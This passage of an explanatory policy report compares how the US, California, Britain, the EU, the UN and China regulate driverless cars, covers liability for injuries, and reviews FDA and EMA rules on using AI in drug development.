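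| European Union | Test results, a safety case and a sound safety organization, to a national approval authority | It reports safety problems, and the authority can withdraw approval |
| China | Results from each stage of testing, to ministries and city governments | Authorities can suspend the service |

### Self-certification in the United States

American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not how software drives, so a company can truthfully certify a car that fails to stop for school buses. Once cars are on the road, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and order recalls. Its standing order from 2021 also requires companies to report crashes, the most serious ones within five days.

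The equipment standards do restrict cars without pedals or a steering wheel, but a company can apply for an exemption, which normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. In August 2025 NHTSA gave Zoox a narrower exemption to demonstrate its robotaxis without manual controls. In June 2026 the government proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The change would remove an obstacle for manufacturers without requiring any evidence of how their cars drive. A requirement for such evidence may follow, since Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that officials are also working on rules for how driverless cars behave on the road.

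For now, the states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California asks for much more than Texas, which authorizes commercial services largely on the company's own statements, for example that its cars can obey traffic law.

### California's permits and restrictions

Under rules that California's DMV adopted on April 28, 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to offer a service to the public. Each stage of testing requires at least 50,000 miles for an ordinary car. No other state requires a set number of test miles, according to Sidley Austin's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

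Waymo's fleet now covers 50,000 miles in about two hours. If a newcomer drove that far without an injury crash, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its injury-crash rate at 60 per million miles, about 16 times the 3.77 that Waymo uses as its benchmark for human drivers. The requirement can keep out a car that drives very badly, but meeting it is almost no evidence that a car is as safe as a human driver.

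The safety case therefore has to supply most of the evidence. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* asks for a "comprehensive description" of it and lets the department consult outside experts. A company that wants to add roads or conditions must update the safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles. But the rules set no maximum crash rate, and the company itself certifies that it is satisfied the cars are safe, so even the strictest American state relies heavily on the company's judgment.

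California's rules are stronger after release. Companies must report crashes, miles driven, and each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to take over or retrieve it. Only Waymo has volunteered its mileage so far. If the DMV publishes the reports, outsiders could have reliable crash rates for Waymo's rivals for the first time. The state will keep collecting crash reports even if the federal government stops, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

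Police could not previously ticket a driverless car because a citation had to go to a licensed person. Since July 1, 2026, they have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead (Los Angeles Times, *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, 2026). The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a danger of injury. According to the Assembly's review, the rules have two weaknesses: a notice carries no set penalty, and police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may learn of a violation only from the company responsible.

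The rules also respond to the San Francisco power cut, when one emergency call to Waymo was on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency area electronically, companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

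The most useful change is probably the power to impose partial restrictions. Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, it had to get Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. The DMV can now limit how many cars a company runs and where, when and in what weather they drive, or require a person in the car. November's freeway ban was one such restriction, and according to CBS News, it will stay in place until Waymo shows that its corrections work. NHTSA, by contrast, has to prove that a car has a defect before it can force a recall.

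### The federal bills

Two bills in Congress would write safety cases into federal law. One of them, the SELF DRIVE Act, covers driverless vehicles in general. A House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. States could no longer keep a driverless vehicle off the market if its manufacturer had developed a safety case. Sidley Austin expects complex questions about how much authority the states would keep, including whether California could still ban a fleet from freeways.

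The bill would also require companies to report crashes to a national database within 30 days of the crash, or 10 days of learning of it, and states could not demand the same data directly, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026). The current federal order requires faster reporting. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) says an earlier draft called for quarterly reports of miles driven in commercial service, which would let regulators calculate nationwide crash rates.

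The other bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, is a five-year funding package for roads, bridges, rail and transit. Its rules on driverless vehicles cover only commercial vehicles, such as trucks and buses. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on May 22, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that their driverless trucks are at least as safe as trucks with human drivers.

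A law can require a safety case without requiring prior approval. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* explains that the manufacturer would use the safety case to certify its own truck. A company could therefore be convinced by its own weak argument and put the truck on the road. The requirement would still be worth having, because after a crash investigators could compare the company's claims with what happened.

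### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain requires prior authorization under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, and the government can authorize a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must write safety principles with the aim that the cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads should be safer overall with them than without them (a positive risk balance). A fleet that was only as safe as the average driver, with drunk drivers included in the average, would not meet these aims.

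Each authorized vehicle must have a company, called the authorized self-driving entity, that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The company must be reputable, financially sound and able to meet its obligations. A service with nobody in charge inside the car also needs a licensed operator to deal with matters such as breakdowns. If a vehicle runs a red light while driving itself, the government can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the authorization.

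The Act also requires the government to monitor how the cars perform and publish a report every year. Special inspectors can investigate incidents to find out what went wrong without assigning blame, as air-accident investigators do. Engineers may speak more openly to these inspectors than to an injured person's lawyer. But a company manager who gives the government false safety information can go to prison for two years, or for up to 14 if someone dies or is seriously injured.

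Cruise's punishment in the United States was mild by comparison. It paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000 for reports that left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Those sums were trivial because General Motors had put billions into the business, but losing its California permits cost Cruise far more.

Most of the British system is not yet operating. In June 2025 the government brought forward pilots of small taxi-like and bus-like services without safety drivers to spring 2026, and it plans to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Pilot operators apply for a separate passenger permit, and taxi-like services need the consent of the local licensing authority.

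### Type approval in Europe and the new UN rules

In the European Union, a national authority must approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell cars built to it, a process called type approval. Regulation 2022/1426, the source of the indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, extends type approval to fully automated vehicles that operate in a defined area or follow a fixed route, and to automated valet parking. It allows only small series, up to 1,500 passenger cars of each type a year, though an exception is being prepared for valet parking. National and local governments still decide whether a driverless service may operate on their streets.

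Op den Camp and de Gelder describe how the assessment works under a method developed at the United Nations. The manufacturer tests the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads. Auditors examine the manufacturer's test methods and how it manages safety, and the manufacturer submits a safety case to the approval authority. The authority can read the test reports and repeat some of the tests. Monitoring continues once the cars are in service. Before release, the authority sees much more than NHTSA does, but it depends mainly on tests that the manufacturer designed and ran.

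On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous cars, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human. The company must have an audited safety management system and credible simulations, keep monitoring its cars, and record safety data. A safety case combines the evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

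The same rules have different effects in different countries because governments adopted them under two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement, including EU members, Britain and Japan, accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Each of these countries has to put the rules into effect through its own rulemaking, as Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains, so the American vote did not end self-certification. A UN official quoted in the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

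Mutual recognition spares companies from repeating the same tests in dozens of countries, but a mistake by one approval authority can put a faulty car on the roads in all of them.

### China's permits

Chinese ministries decide which automated vehicles may be sold, and city governments license robotaxi services. A company typically begins with staff in the car, moves on to driverless tests, and later gets permission to charge passengers. The Apollo Go shutdown in Wuhan happened despite city permits. The national government is drafting mandatory standards for level 3 and level 4 systems, based on the UN rules but with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). China led the drafting of the core of the UN text, so its own standards will probably take a similar approach.

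### Prior approval or correction afterward

Companies have reasonable arguments against strict prior approval. No developer can drive hundreds of millions of miles before release, so a regulator who demanded statistical proof on deaths would in effect ban the cars. If the cars are safer than human drivers, each year of delay leads to more deaths. Approval could also slow repairs. Waymo took 18 days to update its fleet after deciding not to delay the school-bus fix, and a three-month government review would have left the faulty software on the road for most of the school term. Companies also dislike having to follow different rules in each state, and Tesla and Honda support a single national framework.

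Some companies do not object to permits themselves. The industry's US association praised California's new rules as a "clear, workable path", according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*.

Advocates of prior approval argue that people outside the car never agreed to a test, and that self-certification leaves the company that profits from a release as the only judge of whether its evidence is good enough. A recall usually comes after the public has faced the danger. A regulator who reads the safety case before release can ask why a single operator is enough or why the software does not account for jaywalkers, questions to which Uber's self-driving division had no good answer before the crash in Tempe.

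Prior approval would have done much less to prevent Waymo's recent faults. An update in August 2025 introduced the school-bus fault, when the service was already carrying the public. The freeway fault appeared in construction zones that nobody could have listed in an application. A regulator would have to examine every update to catch such faults in advance, and even Waymo's engineers, who know the software far better, missed them.

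Crash reporting would not have revealed these faults either, because passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone is not a crash, and neither were the 11 entries into closed freeway lanes that autumn. Police notices and the Austin school district's records were more useful because they recorded dangerous behavior before it killed someone. Reporting rules should therefore cover serious traffic violations as well as crashes, and require mileage data so that regulators can calculate rates.

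An independent audit, such as the one of Waymo's safety programs, mainly checks whether a company follows its own process, so it is a poor substitute for the power to take the company's cars off the road.

Expanding a fleet in stages limits the harm from whatever the first review misses, as Waymo's own mileage caps do for new software. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would probably kill nobody in a first stage of 1 million miles, but about 22 people in a year if it drove 200 million miles. The regulator could use the record of injuries and traffic violations from each stage to decide on the next stage.

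The best arrangement seems to be a modest check before release, small first stages, and strong powers for regulators to restrict the service afterward. The check would require a safety case that outsiders have examined, but the case would not be treated as proof of how often rare deaths will occur. Companies could release repairs immediately and submit the evidence for them soon afterward, but they would need permission before releasing updates that add freeways or a new city. California comes closest to this, although it should attach penalties to police notices and publish more of the safety cases. A federal law that set a minimum standard and let states restrict a dangerous service would be better than one that replaced the states' powers with a company's own certificate.

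### Who pays the injured person

If a robotaxi misjudges a gap and breaks a cyclist's leg, its permission to operate does not determine who pays for the treatment and lost wages.

In Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim. This applies to cars that the government has recognized as self-driving. The victim has to show that the car caused the injury, but does not have to find an error in the software. If the victim was partly to blame, the insurer pays less. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and has the experts and the budget to do so. If owners knowingly fail to install a safety-critical update, the policy may exclude their own injuries.

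In the United States, the cyclist would usually claim against the company under state law. A product-liability claim typically requires proof that the design was defective, often by showing that a safer design was practical. Proving this about a neural network could take expert witnesses months. If the experts cost $200,000 and the injury is worth $80,000, the claim makes no financial sense. The cyclist could instead argue that the company drove negligently, as if it were a human driver who had misjudged the same gap. Negligence is much simpler to prove, but courts have decided few such cases about driverless cars, partly because companies settle.

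Juries can also divide the blame. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. A robotaxi has no driver to blame, so the company will probably bear a larger share. California requires companies to show they can pay judgments by having $5 million in insurance or equivalent security. For driverless trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act is written to leave questions of liability to the courts, according to FreightWaves.

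Regulatory approval does not normally end liability. American law still allows claims against the maker of a car that meets every federal standard, and FDA approval does not by itself protect the maker of a brand-name drug from claims that its warnings were inadequate. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over rofecoxib, which the FDA had approved.

### Software and undiscoverable defects in EU law

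The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into national law by the same date. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it holds manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. In many European countries a traffic victim first claims from the car's insurer, so the directive will often matter most when insurers try to recover what they have paid.

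The directive explicitly treats software as a product. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the car went on sale. It can no longer do so if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Under the directive, a company in Waymo's position could not have defended the school-bus fault by proving that its cars handled buses correctly when they left the factory.

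Claims also become easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, such as the car's recordings, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely. The cyclist might not have to explain why a neural network misjudged the gap.

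Cars on the market before the date remain under the old rules unless an update modifies them so substantially that the law treats them as new products. Lawyers will probably argue about which updates qualify, because a fleet may receive many a year and few will clearly make a car a new product.

Manufacturers are still not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defense depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a company cannot excuse itself by saying that its own engineers had not noticed the defect. For a car, the relevant time now includes the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the software. Even if no one could have foreseen the first entry into a closed freeway lane, the same defense would have failed six months later.

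The defense matters more for medicines, because nobody can repair the molecule and the first sign of a rare harm may be an injury. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 20,000, and no test available at the time could have revealed it. The first victims might receive nothing from the manufacturer. Patients who took packs sold after the danger became discoverable would have a much better claim, unless the company had added a clear warning, since a drug with such a warning may not be legally defective.

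An English court interpreted the defense narrowly in 2001, under the earlier European rules. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions when no test could find the virus in a particular bag. The court still ruled for them because doctors knew that some blood carried the infection. A drug company would therefore probably fail with this defense if researchers knew of a danger but could not tell which patients it would affect. Better toxicity software could narrow the defense further, since a victim could argue that an accessible program would have predicted the harm.

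EU countries may also refuse the defense. Spain has long denied it to makers of medicines, and Germany holds drug companies liable under a separate medicines law that does not include it. A patient injured by an unforeseeable side effect could therefore receive compensation in Spain but not in a country that allows the defense.

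## Regulating the use of AI in developing medicines

Drug regulators have no special procedure for approving an AI-designed medicine. They judge the molecule by its test and trial results, regardless of whether a chemist or a program proposed it. Car regulators have to assess the software itself, because it does the driving.

This approach is sensible as long as the tests and trials are good. It works less well if the evidence also comes from AI, or if regulators relax the later tests that would catch a bad design.

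### Where the FDA draws the line

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance, covers AI models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality for a regulatory decision. It excludes drug discovery and office work such as drafting an application. The FDA doesn't explain why it excludes discovery, but the likely reason is that an error there produces a poor candidate, which later tests can reveal, while an error in the evidence can mislead the people who judge those tests.

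Whether the guidance applies depends on how a company uses an AI model. It does not cover using a toxicity model to choose which molecules to make, but it does cover submitting the same model's predictions in place of an animal study.

The guidance was still a draft in summer 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The agency has experience with AI, since its drug center handled more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. But Commissioner Marty Makary, who strongly promoted AI, and the agency's chief AI officer have both left, according to Bilodeau's (2026) *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* In September the agency created the post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals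 AI revolution is coming*.

Even a final version would contain only recommendations, but existing drug law is binding, and the FDA already applies it to companies that rely on AI. In April 2026, the agency sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used an AI tool to write product specifications and manufacturing procedures. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* reports that when inspectors found gaps in the checks on the manufacturing process, company representatives said the AI had not told them about the requirements.

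### The seven-step assessment

The FDA recommends a seven-step credibility assessment for AI within its scope. One of its examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home instead. The FDA works through the first three steps for this example. The details given here for the other four are invented.

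| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Which participants can safely go home after a dose? |
| 2. Define the context of use | The model predicts each person's risk from lab values and other data collected before the dose. Nothing else decides who goes home. |
| 3. Assess the model risk | High |
| 4. Plan the evidence | Test the model on a separate trial. Of the people it would send home, no more than 1 in 1,000 may have the reaction. |
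| 5. Carry out the plan | Run the model on the records of 1,000 participants. |
| 6. Report the results and any changes to the plan | The model would have sent 600 people home, and 2 of them had the reaction. |
| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate | No. Two in 600 is 1 in 300. |

The company can run this test without endangering anyone, because all the participants in the separate trial stayed in hospital and their records show who had the reaction. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 had it and the model caught 18 of them. A plain accuracy score would be a poor measure of the model's performance, since a model that sent everyone home would be right 98 percent of the time. Even a perfect result would not have been enough, because by the rule of three, 600 people without a reaction rule out only rates above 1 in 200. The company would need 3,000 to show that it meets its own limit.

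The evidence has to be this strong because of the risk rating in step 3, which combines two factors. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the harm from a wrong decision would be. Both are high here, since the decision is based on the model alone and a mistake could leave someone at home with a life-threatening reaction.

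The FDA contrasts this with a camera system that checks how full injection vials are. A wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence is again high. But staff also measure a sample from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium. For a high-risk model, the FDA expects stricter performance criteria and more detail about the training data, the design and the tests.

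A company whose model isn't good enough can collect more data, change the model or give up on using it. It can also reduce the model's influence, for example by having a doctor examine everyone before they leave. That helps only if the doctor sometimes overrules the model, so the FDA recommends testing the model together with the person who uses it.

As with self-driving cars, test results for one version of an AI model may not hold after an update. Rahul Gupta, president of the AI drug company GATC Health, recommends freezing models for regulatory use and treating their output as supporting evidence (BioSpace, *3 Top Challenges Facing Regulatory Professionals Right Now*).

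### The European position

The European Medicines Agency takes nearly the same view. Its 2024 reflection paper on AI treats drug discovery as a low-risk use because a model that performs badly mainly hurts the company. That is mostly right, but a badly designed drug can also hurt the volunteers who take the first doses. The EMA says companies should follow the usual standards for nonclinical research if a model's results become part of the evidence for approval. For late-stage trials, it wants companies to freeze their models before they see which patients received the drug, so that nobody can adjust a model to improve the result.

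On January 14, 2026, the two agencies published ten joint principles for using AI, from early research to safety monitoring (EMA, 2026). They include a clear context of use, data governance and a risk-based approach. The principles are voluntary, and Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) describes them as a basis for later guidance. The document is two pages long, and Gurpreet Gill-Sangha, a former FDA scientist, told BioSpace that it has no depth. That criticism seems fair, because a company could not use the document to work out how many participants it needs to test a model like the one in the hospital example. The document is mainly useful as a sign that both agencies will ask similar questions.

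The EU's AI Act adds little regulation to drug discovery. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A program built only to design molecules would seem to qualify, while a general-purpose model that chemists also use would not. Outside discovery, most uses of AI in developing and monitoring medicines will also fall outside the Act's high-risk requirements, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026). The exemption does not affect medicines law, so an AI-designed drug still has to pass every test that a conventional drug would.

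### Replacing animal tests

Both agencies leave drug discovery unregulated because they trust the tests that follow, and the FDA is changing some of those tests. Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests in 2022. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to reduce them, starting with antibodies. In September 2026 it issued a rule that replaces many references to "animal" studies in its regulations with "nonclinical" studies, a term that also covers cell tests, organ chips (small devices lined with living human cells) and computer models. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* explains that the rule creates no new testing requirements. The rule is due to take effect on February 4, 2027, unless the FDA withdraws it after significant objections.

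The FDA argues that animal tests often predict human reactions poorly, noting that more than 90 percent of drugs that look safe and effective in animals are never approved. That figure overstates how often animal safety tests fail, because many of those drugs were rejected for lack of benefit. Olson's study of drugs that were toxic in people is better evidence. In that study, 29 percent of the toxicities had no counterpart in animal tests.

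A later study by Monticello and colleagues (2017) followed 182 drug candidates from animal tests into early human trials. People showed a given type of harm 43 percent of the time when animals had shown it, and 14 percent of the time when animals had not. Harm in people was therefore about three times as likely after harm in animals, which makes these tests informative but far from reliable. The human trials were short, so the study provides little evidence about harm that takes months to develop.

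Some replacements for animal studies look promising. Ewart and colleagues (2022) tested 27 drugs on a chip lined with human liver cells. The chip detected 87 percent of the drugs that damage the liver and raised no false alarms. But 27 drugs is a small sample, and several of the researchers worked for the company that sells the chip. A liver chip also cannot detect heart problems. The FDA says that animal studies may remain important for detecting harm from interactions between organs.

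Starting with antibodies is reasonable, because tests on monkeys missed the danger of the antibody TGN1412. But the original tests on human cells missed it too, so regulators should require evidence that each replacement for an animal test detects a specific kind of harm. The FDA asks for roughly this in its draft guidance of March 2026, although it is willing to consider methods without formal validation.

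Regulators should be most cautious about computer models when AI also designed the drug. The toxicity model in the earlier example passed 20 harmful molecules. If the company submitted that model's predictions in place of an animal study, the model would pass the same 20 again. An independent test that catches 70 percent of harmful molecules would catch 14 of them. Regulators should therefore not accept a model as a safety test for molecules that the same model, or one trained on much the same data, helped to select.

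### Fewer trials before approval

The FDA has traditionally wanted two convincing trials before approving a drug, although since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence. In February 2026 Makary and Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's center for biologics, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial would become the default. They argued that modern science gives regulators other ways to confirm a result. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reports that acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas has since retreated from policies Makary announced in journals, so the future of the one-trial default is uncertain.

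By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two. If 200 useless drugs were tested, about five would pass a single trial, but probably none would pass two. If one trial were enough for approval, patients would suffer the side effects of those five drugs for no benefit. A stricter statistical threshold in a single trial would solve this problem, but it would not help if the trial measured the wrong thing or enrolled unusual patients.

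Running one trial instead of two also usually means fewer people take the drug. If Takeda had run only the larger of its two main zasocitinib trials, 693 fewer people would have taken part.

The case for a single trial is strongest for rare and fatal diseases. *FDA alignment is critical to serving the rare disease community*, an opinion article Gupta co-wrote, gives the example of Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with the disease often lose the ability to walk before adolescence, and there may be too few patients for repeated trials. Gupta accepts that a single trial must measure a meaningful outcome and have a credible comparison group, and that the company and the regulator must agree on the standard beforehand. His company would benefit from faster approvals, but these conditions are sound. They do not justify relying on a single trial for psoriasis, which has many patients and several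 good treatments.

Accelerated approval goes further by allowing a company to sell a drug for a serious disease on indirect evidence of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, while another trial tests whether patients live longer or feel better. Patients who would have died waiting can gain years. But Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (*JAMA*, 2024) found that confirmatory trials had shown a benefit for only 43 percent of 46 cancer uses that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. In Downing's study, drugs approved this way also had about twice as many later safety events as other drugs.

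Removing a drug from the market after it fails its confirmatory trial can take years. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, yet the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A 2022 law lets the FDA require that the confirmatory trial has begun before it grants accelerated approval, which should help.

Each of these changes may be defensible, but together they could let a molecule that AI designed for a new target skip some animal tests, go through one trial and reach patients on an indirect sign of benefit. Surveillance after approval would then have to catch most of the less common harms. The same would be true of a conventional drug, but with AI, many more new molecules may be developed this way.

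The FDA also uses AI in its own work, including a language model called Elsa that helps staff summarize reports. FDA employees told CNN in 2025 that Elsa had invented studies, so reviewers still need to read the original data. In two cancer trials, the agency is testing separate technology that lets its scientists see results as they emerge, instead of waiting, as they normally do, for companies to analyze and submit them. This could help the agency notice a dangerous side effect sooner.

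### Proposals for AI-designed medicines

Some people want rules specifically for AI-designed drugs. The main objection is that a drug's origin does not matter once sound trials have tested it. This is largely correct for common harms, but it does not refute every proposal.

One proposal is to make companies disclose how they used AI in discovery. For most drugs, this would not change the assessment. Disclosure matters when a model also supplies safety evidence, because a reviewer can't tell whether that evidence is independent without knowing which models selected the molecule and their training data. A requirement limited to those cases would be worthwhile. Labeling pill bottles to show that AI was used would not help patients, because they could not tell from the label whether the drug was more dangerous.

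A public registry of AI-designed drug candidates would help test the claim that a drug's origin is irrelevant, though it would not help the FDA decide about any one drug. Existing counts of AI-discovered drugs probably miss some that companies quietly dropped. A registry that listed every candidate before its first human trial would include them, and it would let analysts pool safety reports on drugs from the same program. Since there is no agreed definition of "AI-designed", the registry should record specific facts, such as whether software chose the target and whether it generated the molecule. Governments could add these items to existing trial registries at little cost. Naming the step at which a company used AI reveals very little, though companies may object that it exposes trade secrets.

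Stricter rules for first human trials would do the most to protect people, because the first volunteers take a drug before any trial has shown what it does in humans. The EMA already asks for extra caution with drugs that have risky mechanisms. Regulators could go further and treat every target that no drug has acted on in people as high-risk until the first results are in. Researchers would give each new dose to one volunteer, then wait before giving it to the rest. With eight dose levels and a two-day wait at each, this would add only 16 days to a program that takes years. Longer waits would make sense for drugs whose effects build up slowly, like the one tested in Rennes.

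This rule should depend on whether a drug's target is new, not on whether AI helped design the drug. A rule for new targets would have covered TGN1412 and rentosertib but not zasocitinib, whose target was already familiar. A rule for AI-designed drugs would have missed TGN1412 and might have covered zasocitinib.
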